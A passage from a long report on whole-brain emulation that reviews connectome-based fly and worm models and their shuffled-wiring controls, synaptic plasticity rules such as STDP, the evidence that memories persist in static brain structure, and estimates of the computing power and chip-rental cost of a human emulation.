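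BAAIWorm reproduces one behaviour. It includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, well short of the 90% that the 2025 criteria require of a whole-brain model.

### A fly brain with one free parameter

A fruit fly has over 400 times as many neurons as a worm, but modellers have had more success with the fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map as leaky integrate-and-fire units. They did not train the model. They gave every neuron the same resting voltage, threshold and time constants, which they took from earlier studies of flies.

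To assign signs, they used software predictions of the transmitter at each synapse. If more than half of a neuron's output sites seemed to release GABA or glutamate, they made the whole neuron inhibitory. They made all the others excitatory, including the roughly 7% that seem to release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, which mostly act as neuromodulators. The strength of a connection from neuron j to neuron i is then

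w_ji = (+1 or −1) × number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts

The value 0.275 is the model's only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues chose it so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would make MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube), fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. With the model's time constants, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to be active at the same instant to make a resting neuron fire.

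In their simulated experiments, Shiu and colleagues made some neurons fire and saw which others responded. They compared the results with earlier experiments and with new ones of their own. In the largest new test, for each of 106 cell types, they bred flies in which red light activated that type, shone the light and watched whether the fly lifted its proboscis.

| Question | Cell types tested | Model correct |
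|---|---|---|
| Does it respond to sugar? | 10 | 10 |
| Can activating it trigger feeding movements? (sugar-responsive types) | 10 | 8 |
| Does the model detect that it is necessary for feeding on sugar? | 5 | 3 |
| Does activating it extend the proboscis? (large screen) | 106 | 101 |
| Does silencing it reduce the response to water, as predicted? | 6 | 5 |
| Does silencing it leave the response to water unchanged, as predicted? | 5 | 4 |

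The model's most impressive results were ones the researchers didn't expect. It predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to very concentrated sugar. Biologists had thought these neurons signaled an attractive taste, but experiments confirmed both predictions.

The model also did well on grooming. It predicted that only one of two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna would activate aBN1, a neuron that triggers antennal grooming, and recordings from live flies showed the same. Synapse counts alone would suggest that both groups activate aBN1, since the first connects directly to it through 103 synapses and the second through 78. In the model, the second group fails to activate aBN1 because it also excites neurons that seem to inhibit aBN1, but nobody had yet tested this explanation.

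### 91%, 95% or 84%

Shiu and colleagues could check 164 predictions, of which 91% were correct. The announcement of a later project, reposted in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, credits the model with predicting motor behaviour at 95% accuracy. That figure probably comes from the large screen, where 101 of 106 predictions (95%) were correct.

Most cell types in that screen did not make the proboscis extend, so a model that always predicted no extension would have scored 87%. The actual model did better, correctly identifying 10 of the 14 types that extend the proboscis and wrongly predicting extension for only one of the other 92. Excluding the screen, the model's predictions were 84% accurate, which is a fairer summary of its performance.

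Shiu and colleagues also shuffled the connection strengths randomly as a control. Sugar then activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, whereas it always did with the real strengths. Changing the free parameter by 30% in either direction left accuracy at 85–88%. The results were more sensitive to the assumption that glutamate inhibits. When the researchers made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false alarm rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

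The failures follow from what the model omits. Its neurons are silent until excited, so inhibiting one has no effect unless it is already active. Real neurons are often active at rest, and some can trigger feeding by releasing others from inhibition. This may be why the model was wrong about a cell type called Phantom. It also failed to identify Usnea as important, and Usnea may rely on neuropeptides, which the model omits. Shiu and colleagues don't trust the model's absolute firing rates and mostly interpret large differences between conditions.

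This is good evidence that a fly's wiring contains a lot of information about which neurons take part in simple reflexes. However, feeding and antennal grooming are short, well-studied pathways, and most of the tests had yes-or-no answers. The model includes about 91% of the neurons in the FlyWire brain, just over the threshold for a whole brain. But it gives every neuron the same electrical properties, so it doesn't clearly meet the requirement for diverse cell types.

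### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to groom and eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon claimed to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body and produced several behaviours for the first time. Eon also said it had "uploaded" a fly.

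Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more careful and describes the work as an integration of existing parts. The brain is Shiu and colleagues' model, and Lappalainen and colleagues' model supplies visual activity. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation with 87 joints, which the team ran in the MuJoCo physics engine.

The brain model and the virtual body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touches sugar, the software activates its sugar-sensing neurons, and virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in its antennae. The brain model then runs until the next exchange, when the software reads a few of its output neurons. Neuron types DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 sets forward speed, MN9 starts feeding, and others start grooming. In a real fly, over 1,000 descending neurons carry signals from the brain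 to the nerve cord.

Controllers already trained to imitate walking flies, rather than the brain model, work out how to move the simulated fly's six legs. A real fly does this with its nerve cord, which Eon's model lacks. The write-up compares the output neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals. The team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. Eon calls the visual activity "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does, and the company had not yet made the body escape from approaching objects. This is a reasonable way to build a demonstration, but it means that the movements people found so lifelike came mostly from the trained controllers.

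Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected that a body with ready-made walking and grooming can turn even bad signals into plausible behaviour. The simple setting makes the problem worse, since it may leave only one sensible thing to do at each moment. A short program that started grooming when there was dust and feeding when there was sugar could produce a similar video. The demonstration therefore adds little to the evidence from Shiu and colleagues' original tests.

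In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu largely accepted the criticism of the word "upload". "This is not a full blown copy of a fly," he told the magazine, and suggested calling it an embodied model instead.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

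Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that realistic walking proves little about a brain model. They connected the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly. Sensors in the fly's body sent signals through random connections to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, and the researchers kept the worm's wiring fixed. An artificial network then turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. They trained this network by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, rewarding it for matching the leg movements of real flies more closely.

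The resulting creature walked very realistically, with natural joint angles and leg coordination. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more leg motor neurons than a worm has neurons. All the learning took place in the added network, so the worm's brain only had to supply activity varied enough for the network to use.

Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have done just as well, but they did not test this. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* asked them to try random and shuffled networks. One reviewer pointed out that worms crawl rhythmically, so their wiring might be useful for walking. Another suspected that the same result would be harder to get with a behaviour such as visual navigation. These are good objections to the claim that any network would work, but walking still isn't evidence that a model is accurate.

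A simulated fly can also walk convincingly without a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks, flies and steers using its eyes, controlled by a network trained to imitate real flies. Since models with the wrong brain or no biological brain can produce lifelike movement, such movement is very weak evidence that a model's brain is accurate.

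### Rewiring the fly

A better test is to scramble the wiring and see what gets worse. If a shuffled network behaves just as well, the behaviour doesn't depend on the measured connections. Completely random wiring may fail for uninteresting reasons, such as having too few strong connections, so a tougher control keeps each neuron's number of inputs and outputs and changes only its partners.

In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison with the male fly map that came out in September. They simulated 10,173 neurons of the leg system, with connection strengths fixed by synapse counts, and activated the two descending neurons that start walking in real flies. They then built rewired versions that preserved more and more of the original structure, and repeated the work with an older map of another male's nerve cord.

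The rewired networks had no trouble producing a rhythm. During a search over different settings, 19 of 40 rewired versions of the new map became more rhythmic than the real network ever did. The difference was in how opposing muscles worked together. To bend and straighten a leg, a fly has to alternate between the two groups of muscles at each joint, and Guan and colleagues scored this as

S = average over joints of −(correlation between the two groups' activity)

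Joints where either group is barely active count as zero. A score of 1 means perfect alternation, and a negative score means the two groups tend to act together. The real network scored 0.31, and the best rewired one scored about 0.15. With the older map, the scores were 0.17 and 0.08.

Guan and colleagues then swapped about 27% of the input between opposing muscle groups while barely changing the total excitation and inhibition of each motor neuron. The score for the new map fell to −0.08, though the rhythm continued. The older map showed the same loss of coordination, but its results did not meet some of the criteria the researchers had set in advance. These results are strong evidence that the wiring contributes to coordination in the model. However, a score of 0.31 is still far from perfect alternation, and the simulated muscle signals did not move a body.

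### Navigation without training

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated a fly's whole nervous system in a virtual body and ran similar controls. They used a map of 172,433 neurons from a female fly and kept the parameters of Shiu and colleagues' model. Two fixed rules, with no learning, connected the network to the NeuroMechFly body. The virtual flies searched nine arenas for 32 odour sources hidden behind walls.

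| Condition | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired, keeping each neuron's signs and number of connections | 18% |
| Mushroom body (a centre for smell and learning) disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |
| Same leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The large gap between the first two rows is the best result so far for an untrained model in a body. The last row shows that the fly wasn't just following a lucky sequence of movements. The lesion result is less informative than it looks. Disabling the mushroom body was bound to disrupt steering because the modellers' own rule uses its output to scale the fly's turns.

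Before using a virtual body, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways with known functions. Only seven passed outright, which required that the signal get through, disappear when the wiring was shuffled, and meet a criterion set in advance. Several others passed only under special conditions. For example, the neuron that triggers escape could drive a jump muscle only after the researchers added an electrical connection that the map lacks. Some of the passes also look doubtful. The neuron DNa02 activated the legs on the correct side, but this turned the virtual fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

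The model's internal activity was also wrong. A single odour activated 68% of the mushroom body's main cells, compared with 5–10% in a real fly. Minnick and colleagues brought this close to the normal range by cutting the strength of one class of synapses to 15% of the original. The change was small, but making it required knowing the normal activity level from recordings. Software had also labelled an important inhibitory neuron as excitatory.

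### Models built on the male map

The release of the male map prompted many amateur projects within days. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes virtual flies playing video games, controlling robots and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with available code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained too heavily on one song and couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw.

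Some projects are more substantial. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobbyist's simulation of all 166,700 neurons, again with Shiu and colleagues' parameters. A webcam serves as its eyes, its motor neurons drive a small walking machine, and the machine's motion sensors send signals back. *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a network of the same size on a single reprogrammable chip. Simulating a fly's nervous system now takes little hardware, so the remaining difficulty is showing that the simulation is correct. *The cyborg fly* (November 2026) reports that reflexes still work when connected to engineered actuators, but that coordination needs stand-ins.

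### What a convincing test would include

Zanichelli and colleagues want emulations to be tested on how they behave in a body and respond to controlled disturbances, as well as on how well they predict ordinary neural activity. Carboncopies Foundation argues that task performance is the wrong measure, because an ordinary AI system can find food without working like a fly. It holds that an emulation should reproduce the activity of the fly's neurons, such as the pattern that tracks its heading, even when the emulation isn't doing anything in particular.

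A good fly test could combine these ideas. The modellers would fix every setting and publish their predictions. Experimenters would then use freely moving flies, silence or activate neurons that had played no part in building the model, and measure the neural activity and behaviour. The model would have to beat shuffled versions of itself and a simple guess such as "no effect", which did well in the feeding screen. Shiu and colleagues' experiments came closest to this, but their model had no body. Neither Eon's fly nor Minnick and colleagues' has correctly predicted the effect of a new intervention on a live fly.

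The shuffled control matters even if the goal is only capable AI, because a scan isn't worth paying for if random wiring works as well. The evidence for using real wiring is less favourable for trained networks. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's wiring into a controller for a virtual body. But Guan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the apparent advantages of a connectome in trained networks largely disappeared when the comparison networks had the same number of connections per neuron.

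## Learning, memory and the copying of a particular person

None of the fly models in the previous section changes its synapses in response to experience. Such a model scaled up to a human brain would be a frozen emulation, able to react but not to form lasting memories. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needs of two human brain emulations, both without long-term plasticity, and acknowledge that neither could form new memories.

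How much this matters depends on whether the builder wants a generic human-like brain, a brain that can keep learning, or a copy of one individual.

A model of a generic brain, which Sandberg and Bostrom call "species generic", would lack speech and arithmetic if it were assembled from average wiring, because a brain acquires these only through years of experience that change its synapses. Although a generic brain looks like the easiest goal, its builder would have to either raise the model like a child, which requires working plasticity, or scan an adult who had already learned these skills. The scan would have to preserve much of what the adult had learned, even if the builder had no interest in that person's identity.

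A frozen copy of an adult could in principle use the donor's skills and hold a few things in mind for as long as its neurons kept them active. People with severe amnesia live somewhat like this, though many can still learn new motor skills, which a frozen emulation could not. A deployed language model's weights are usually fixed too, but it can refer back to a long text in its context window, while a frozen emulation would have to keep notes. The emulation might do well at tasks that take a few minutes, but it couldn't learn a new job.

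An emulated brain that keeps learning also needs rules for how its synapses and neurons change, and these rules have to keep it stable for years. A copy of a particular person needs that person's own connections and synaptic strengths, and learning rules close enough to the person's that the copy develops as the person might have.

### How synapses change, from milliseconds to weeks

Brains change through several processes that run at different speeds and depend on different molecules.

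| Timescale | What changes | Main molecules and structures |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | a recently active synapse releases more or less transmitter | packets of transmitter, calcium in the sending cell |
| Minutes to hours | a synapse becomes stronger or weaker (long-term potentiation or depression, early phase) | calcium entering through NMDA receptors, enzymes such as CaMKII, AMPA receptors |
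| Hours to days | some of these changes become lasting (late phase) | molecular tags at the synapse, newly made proteins |
| About 12 hours | a neuron fires more easily after learning | the gene regulator CREB, ion channels |
| About a day | a neuron scales all its synapses up or down to keep its activity steady | receptors across the whole cell |
| Days to weeks | synapses form and disappear | dendritic spines, the cell's internal skeleton |

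The 12-hour and one-day figures are the durations used in a network model described in *Challenging the point neuron dogma* (2019). The more detailed of Zanichelli and colleagues' two scenarios includes only the first row.

Luboeinski, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Plastic Arbor*, present software that can simulate several of these processes in neurons with realistic branches. In their model of the late phase, a synapse's strength has two parts:

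w = h + h₀ × z

Here h is the early-phase strength, h₀ is its baseline value, and z is a late-phase component that builds up over about an hour. The synapse gets a tag when h changes by 20% of the baseline, but the threshold for making new proteins is higher, at 50%. A tagged synapse can capture proteins that the cell made in response to activity elsewhere. Whether a weak experience leaves a lasting trace can therefore depend on what else happened around the same time.

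Neighbouring synapses also affect one another. Luboeinski and colleagues simulated four spines on one dendrite and stimulated two of them. Calcium spread along the dendrite and strengthened an unstimulated spine between the two. Another spine, two micrometres from the nearest active one, became weaker. A point-neuron model can't reproduce this unless the modeller adds the distances between synapses separately.

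### Spike-timing-dependent plasticity

The best-known learning rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). In its usual form, a synapse becomes stronger if the sending cell fires shortly before the receiving cell and weaker if it fires shortly after. Luboeinski and colleagues write the rule with two traces that record recent spikes:

da_pre/dt = −a_pre/τ_pre, and a_pre jumps by A_pre at each spike of the sending cell

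da_post/dt = −a_post/τ_post, and a_post jumps by A_post (a negative number) at each spike of the receiving cell

The weight w changes by a_pre whenever the receiving cell fires, and by a_post whenever the sending cell fires. For a single pair of spikes, let Δt be the time of the receiving cell's spike minus the time of the sending cell's. The rule then reduces to

Δw = A_pre × e^(−Δt/τ_pre) if Δt is positive

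Δw = A_post × e^(−|Δt|/τ_post) if Δt is negative

One of their parameter sets has both time constants at 20 milliseconds, A_pre = 0.01, A_post = −0.0105 and a starting weight of 1.0. The last three values are in microsiemens, a unit of electrical conductance. If the receiving cell fires 10 milliseconds after the sending cell, the weight rises by 0.01 × e^(−0.5) = 0.0061, to 1.0061. If the order is reversed, the weight falls by 0.0064, to 0.9936. If the sending cell fires first in 100 such pairs, one second apart, the weight reaches 1.61.

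Small errors in such a rule can build up. Suppose both cells fire five times a second at random, with no relation to each other. The weight then changes on average by

5 × 5 × (0.01 × 0.020 − 0.0105 × 0.020) = −0.00025 per second

which is a loss of 0.9 in an hour, or nearly the whole synapse. If A_post were −0.0095 instead, about 10% weaker, the synapse would gain 0.9 an hour. Real neurons have ways to counter such drift, including the daily scaling in the table, so a modeller would have to get those right too. In a frozen emulation, a wrong synaptic strength at least stays equally wrong.

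### Where the rule breaks down

Experimenters usually measure STDP by making two cells fire in pairs at a steady, slow rhythm. Dembitskaya, Valtcheva and colleagues (2026), in *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window*, tested STDP under more natural conditions. In slices of rat brain, they studied synapses from the cortex to the striatum, a region involved in movement and habits, and gave each synapse 100 pairs of spikes.

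At one pair per second, these synapses followed the opposite of the usual rule. Their response rose to 131% of its original size when the receiving cell fired 13 milliseconds before the sending cell, and fell to 74% when it fired 23 milliseconds after. Other experiments found the usual rule at the same type of synapse when researchers blocked the inhibitory transmitter GABA. A modeller therefore can't assume which firing order strengthens a synapse without knowing its type and chemical surroundings.

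The pairing rate also mattered. At five pairs per second the weakening disappeared, and at ten the synapses strengthened whichever cell fired first. The formula above can't produce this, even with its signs reversed, because it predicts nearly the same change at ten pairs per second as at one. At ten per second the pairs are 100 milliseconds apart, and the traces have almost vanished before the next pair arrives, so spikes from neighbouring pairs alter the predicted change by only about 2%.

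Neurons in a living animal also fire irregularly. Dembitskaya and colleagues kept the average rate at one pair of spikes per second but made the intervals between pairs random. Synapses then strengthened even when the receiving cell fired 51 milliseconds before the sending cell, a timing that had no effect when the pairs were evenly spaced. The weakening at positive delays disappeared.

A better rule can account for some of this. Dembitskaya and colleagues used a model in which calcium accumulates with each spike and changes the synapse when it crosses certain thresholds. After they fitted nine parameters to the steady-rhythm data, the model matched the results at all four rates and predicted the effect of irregular timing at one pair per second. This result is encouraging but covers only one type of synapse in one preparation. *Short-term depression and long-term plasticity together tune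 sensitive range of synaptic plasticity* (2020) describes a similar model with eight free parameters, but the seven to ten data points for each brain area are too few to determine those parameters.

The calcium in the fluid around the cells is another problem. *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression* (2022) reports a concentration of 1 to 1.3 millimoles per litre in a living brain but 2 or more in most experiments. When the modellers lowered the calcium in their simulated cortex to 1.2 millimoles per litre, synapses changed much less, and strengthening required firing rates of at least 30 spikes per second. *A stochastic model of hippocampal synaptic plasticity* (2023) describes a similar effect in experiments on hippocampal slices, where the spike pairs of the classic rule caused either no change or only weakening at realistic calcium levels.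 Inglebert and Debanne (2021), in *Calcium and Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, concluded that it was still unclear whether rules from dishes and slices apply in living animals.

### Why the rules are hard to measure

To find better rules, researchers would ideally examine a synapse's molecules before an animal learns something, and again an hour, a day and a week later. No current method can do this across a whole circuit. Electron and expansion microscopy destroy the tissue, so they show each synapse at a single moment. Researchers can record from a connection in a slice with electrodes for hours, but the late phase of plasticity takes longer. They can image the same spines in a living mouse for weeks, but they see little more than the spines' shape and a few labelled proteins.

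Researchers can instead compare many similar cells that they stop at different times. A 2026 memo on brain emulation, posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates the cost of doing this with neurons grown from human stem cells. Each neuron would take one to three months to mature. Technicians would then stimulate it in a chosen way, wait, preserve it, label its molecules and image it, for about $30–100 per measurement. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, including equipment, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. These figures come from appendices largely written by an AI model, so they are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

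The number of measurements needed is even less certain than the price. If there are 1,000 types of neuron, and researchers test each in ten starting states with ten patterns of input, stopping the experiment at ten different times, they would need a million measurements without repeating any. Ten repeats in each of ten chemical environments would make it a hundred million. The total could be much smaller if many cell types share the same rules. But cultured neurons, the source of the classic STDP rule, lack the inputs and chemistry of a living brain, so researchers would still have to check the results in animals.

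Someone who only wants a capable machine might avoid much of this by giving the emulation an artificial learning rule, like the one Lappalainen and colleagues used to train their fly model. It is unclear whether such training could add knowledge to an emulated human brain without damaging what was already there. Ordinary neural networks often lose old skills when trained on new tasks, and an emulation's existing skills would be the reason for scanning an adult.

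### Evidence that memories survive in static structure

A scan of dead tissue can include a person's memories only if they don't depend on continuous brain activity. There is good evidence that long-term memories don't. In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient deeply and stop the circulation, which temporarily stops the brain's electrical activity. Patients generally wake with their long-term memories and personality intact. *Structural brain preservation* (2024) adds that some avalanche survivors have kept theirs after the cold stopped their hearts. Short-term memories are more likely to be lost.

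Other evidence comes from animals. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports that drugs that block protein production disrupt a memory if an animal receives them during training or soon after, but not six or more days later. This suggests that the brain eventually stores a memory in a stable form. Since 2012, researchers have tagged neurons that were active while a mouse learned something, then made it recall the memory by stimulating those neurons with light. Worms have kept a learned behaviour after researchers froze and revived them, but *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026) acknowledges that one of its authors ran that experiment and that nobody has independently replicated it.

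These results show that memories can survive a pause, but not that a scan would capture them. A cooled brain restarts with all its molecules still in place, whereas a scan records only what the microscope and labels can detect. The experiments with light show which cells can trigger a memory, but not which features of those cells or their synapses store it. Candidates include receptors, ion channels, chemical marks on DNA, the insulation around axons, and the mesh of molecules that surrounds some neurons.

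Cooling also affects synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite a study in which dendritic spines on mature hippocampal neurons disappeared in the cold and reappeared in the same places when the tissue warmed. If human spines do the same when the brain is cooled during surgery, they can't be the only place where the brain stores memories. Something else must store the spines' locations, and a map of a chilled brain might miss both that information and the spines themselves.

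### A survey of neuroscientists

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They recruited 33 through published research on the physical traces of memory and 279 through the abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details.

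The main questions were about a laboratory animal whose brain had been preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes tissue chemically before cooling it for storage. Respondents had to assume the procedure had worked perfectly.

| Question | Recordings available | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Would the brain "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories"? | none specified | 41% |
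| Could an emulation in theory be made that "accurately reproduces the long-term memory behavior of the original brain"? | from other members of the species | 40% |
| The same question about an emulation | from the same animal before it died | 62% |

The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so relatively few respondents gave an answer near the median. Specialists in memory traces had a lower median than the conference group (30% versus 50%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

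The first two medians also seem hard to reconcile. Respondents considered reproducing all of an animal's memory behaviour about as likely as decoding one memory, though it should take far more information. Recordings from other animals might help with the emulation, but probably not that much. Some respondents described their answers as "wild speculation".

In these questions, "structure" meant a static snapshot of the brain that included biomolecules as well as wiring. Most respondents thought that reading out a memory would, in at least some cases, require measuring the types and positions of individual biomolecules. The results therefore support a molecularly labelled map more than a plain electron-microscope connectome.

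Only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the conference group responded to the survey, although the invitation did not reveal the specific questions. The researchers also have a stake in the subject. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. The survey is useful evidence that the question is open. The median respondent did not expect the odds of a human emulation to reach 50% until about 2125.

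### Copying one person

Copying a particular person requires the most accurate scan. Two people who know the same language presumably store it in different synapses, so scan errors can't be corrected using an average brain. A copy that lost the name of the donor's first teacher would fail in a small way, and many such losses would add up.

The emulation's learning rules would also have to match the individual's. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedative, impair the formation of new memories in people who can still hold a conversation. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might likewise seem normal at first, then remember too little or react to events in ways the donor would not have. The donor's family would mind even a moderate change in temperament, though an employer might not.

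Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement over how much of the body a copy needs. A person's motor skills are tuned to the length and weight of their limbs, and hormones constantly affect mood and drives. But people lose limbs, receive new organs and use cochlear implants without becoming someone else. A rough simulated body might be enough if the emulation can adapt to it, which again requires plasticity.

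Some people hope that an emulation could revive the person it copies. *Biostasis* (2024) describes a dispute about whether reproducing what the brain's components compute would be enough for this, or whether the hardware's parts would have to interact physically as neurons do. The answer would matter greatly to a donor but does not affect how well the emulation performs a task.

A copy's memories would be the easiest thing to test, because relatives could ask about events that nobody had written down. It would be much harder to check whether the copy was changing as the donor would have, because the scan leaves no living donor to compare it with.

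Animals allow a cleaner test. Researchers could train a mouse to run a maze with five left-or-right turns, scan its brain and put the emulation in a virtual version of the maze. An emulation with no memory of the route would get all five turns right by chance only once in 32 attempts on average, and emulations of untrained littermates would serve as a control. Fruit flies can learn to avoid a smell that came with an electric shock, so researchers could try a simpler version of this experiment before a mouse connectome is available.

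## The computing power a human emulation needs

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated that a human emulation would need between 10^15 and 10^30 arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s). The range is wide because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues narrowed it by working through two examples. In the simpler one, each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire point, and each spike causes a pulse at the synapse that rises and then fades. In the more detailed one, each neuron has five compartments, the Hodgkin-Huxley equations track the ion channels in each compartment, and synapses become briefly weaker or stronger with use. Both examples are frozen emulations that leave out neuromodulators and the brain's support cells.

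### Counting the operations

The most straightforward simulator updates every neuron and synapse at every time step. Steps are typically 0.1 milliseconds long, so there are 10,000 in each simulated second. To keep pace with a real brain, the computer must perform

FLOP/s = steps per second × (neurons × operations per neuron + synapses × operations per synapse)

The table assumes 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. The operation counts for the detailed case come from the data behind Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates. For the simple case, the table uses 40 operations per millisecond for each neuron, the top of the range they give (4–40), and about four operations for each synapse, the number needed to advance the pulse by one step.

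| | Point neurons | Five-compartment neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per neuron per step | 4 | 345 |
| Operations per synapse per step | 4 | 8 |
| Load from neurons | 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Load from synapses | 6.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Total | 6.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s |

A detailed neuron takes 86 times as much arithmetic as a point neuron, but the total only doubles because there are about 2,000 synapses for every neuron. Synapses account for 98% of the arithmetic in the detailed case, so uncertainty about their number substantially affects the estimate. With 1,000 trillion synapses, the top of the published range, the detailed case would need about 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

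Zanichelli and colleagues compare these loads with Colossus, a cluster that the company xAI built from 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Its theoretical peak is over 10^20 FLOP/s, which suggests that a seventh of it could run the detailed emulation. But an H100 reaches its peak only in special units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, as most AI models require. The brain's connections are sparse and irregular, so a simulator would have to rely mainly on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, which manage 67 trillion operations per second:

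1.4 × 10^19 / (67 × 10^12) ≈ 209,000 chips

Even this estimate is too low, because it assumes that data reaches the arithmetic units in time. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, reading them all 10,000 times a second means moving 27 exabytes (2.7 × 10^19 bytes) per second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes per second from its memory, so this would take about nine million chips. The gap between arithmetic and memory speed has also widened over time. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold.

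### Updating only the active synapses

Nearly all of this work is unnecessary. If a neuron fires about once a second, each of its outgoing synapses receives a spike in only one of every 10,000 steps. An event-driven simulator updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating then how the synapse has changed since its last update.

For example, suppose a spike leaves a synapse with 60% of its full supply of transmitter, and the supply recovers with a time constant of half a second. One second later, the supply is

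1 − 0.4 × e^(−1/0.5) = 0.95, or 95% of full

The simulator gets this from one formula instead of 10,000 small updates. Bringing the whole synapse up to date and delivering the spike takes about 100 operations, so at one spike per second the synapses need

170 × 10^12 × 1 × 100 = 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s

The voltage in a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron changes continuously, so the simulator still has to update the neurons at every step, which takes 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The total is 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 44 times less than before. By these figures, the saving in the detailed case can't exceed a factor of about 47, however rarely the neurons fire, although Zanichelli and colleagues describe it as several orders of magnitude.

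About 4,700 H100s could do this much arithmetic. Learning rules and handling scattered data would raise that count, perhaps severalfold, while lower-precision arithmetic would roughly halve it. Reading the synapses is also no longer a serious obstacle, because the simulator reads each one only about once a second.

### Memory as the limit

The computer must still store every synapse, including the idle ones. Each synapse takes 16 bytes, which hold three numbers that describe its state and one that identifies the neuron it acts on. An emulation that learns would need more memory for values such as traces of recent spikes and calcium levels, which might double the total. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory.

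| Version of the emulation | Bytes per synapse | Memory | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, full precision | 16 | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 |
| Learning, full precision | 32 | 5.4 petabytes | 68,000 |
| Learning, mostly half precision | 20 | 3.4 petabytes | 43,000 |
| The same, without the weakest half of the synapses | 20 | 1.7 petabytes | 21,000 |
| The same, without the weakest three-quarters | 20 | 0.9 petabytes | 11,000 |

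A reasonable estimate is therefore that a complete emulation would need 3 to 5 petabytes, and that 10,000 to 40,000 chips would be enough if its builders can reduce its requirements. The lower half of the chip range depends on deleting synapses. Deleting them might do little harm because many are weak, but nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model. It would be riskier in a copy of a particular person.

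More biological detail would instead increase the computing needed. Zanichelli and colleagues say a highly realistic neuron model might need hundreds of compartments. With 100 per neuron, simulating the neurons alone would take about 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or nearly 90,000 chips, and arithmetic would again be the limit. These estimates cover only running a finished emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues could not give a general estimate for fitting one to data, which may also take a great deal of computing.

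### What an hour would cost

Rental prices for the H100 rose in 2026, even though newer Nvidia chips are faster. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026, updated in November), written for a company that rents out these chips, gives a market median of about $3.39 for on-demand rental. Amazon charges $5.97 for capacity reserved and paid for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated in 2026).

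| Price per chip-hour | 10,000 chips | 20,000 chips | 40,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.35 (one-year contract) | $23,500 | $47,000 | $94,000 |
| $3.39 (on-demand median) | $33,900 | $67,800 | $135,600 |
| $5.97 (reserved in advance) | $59,700 | $119,400 | $238,800 |

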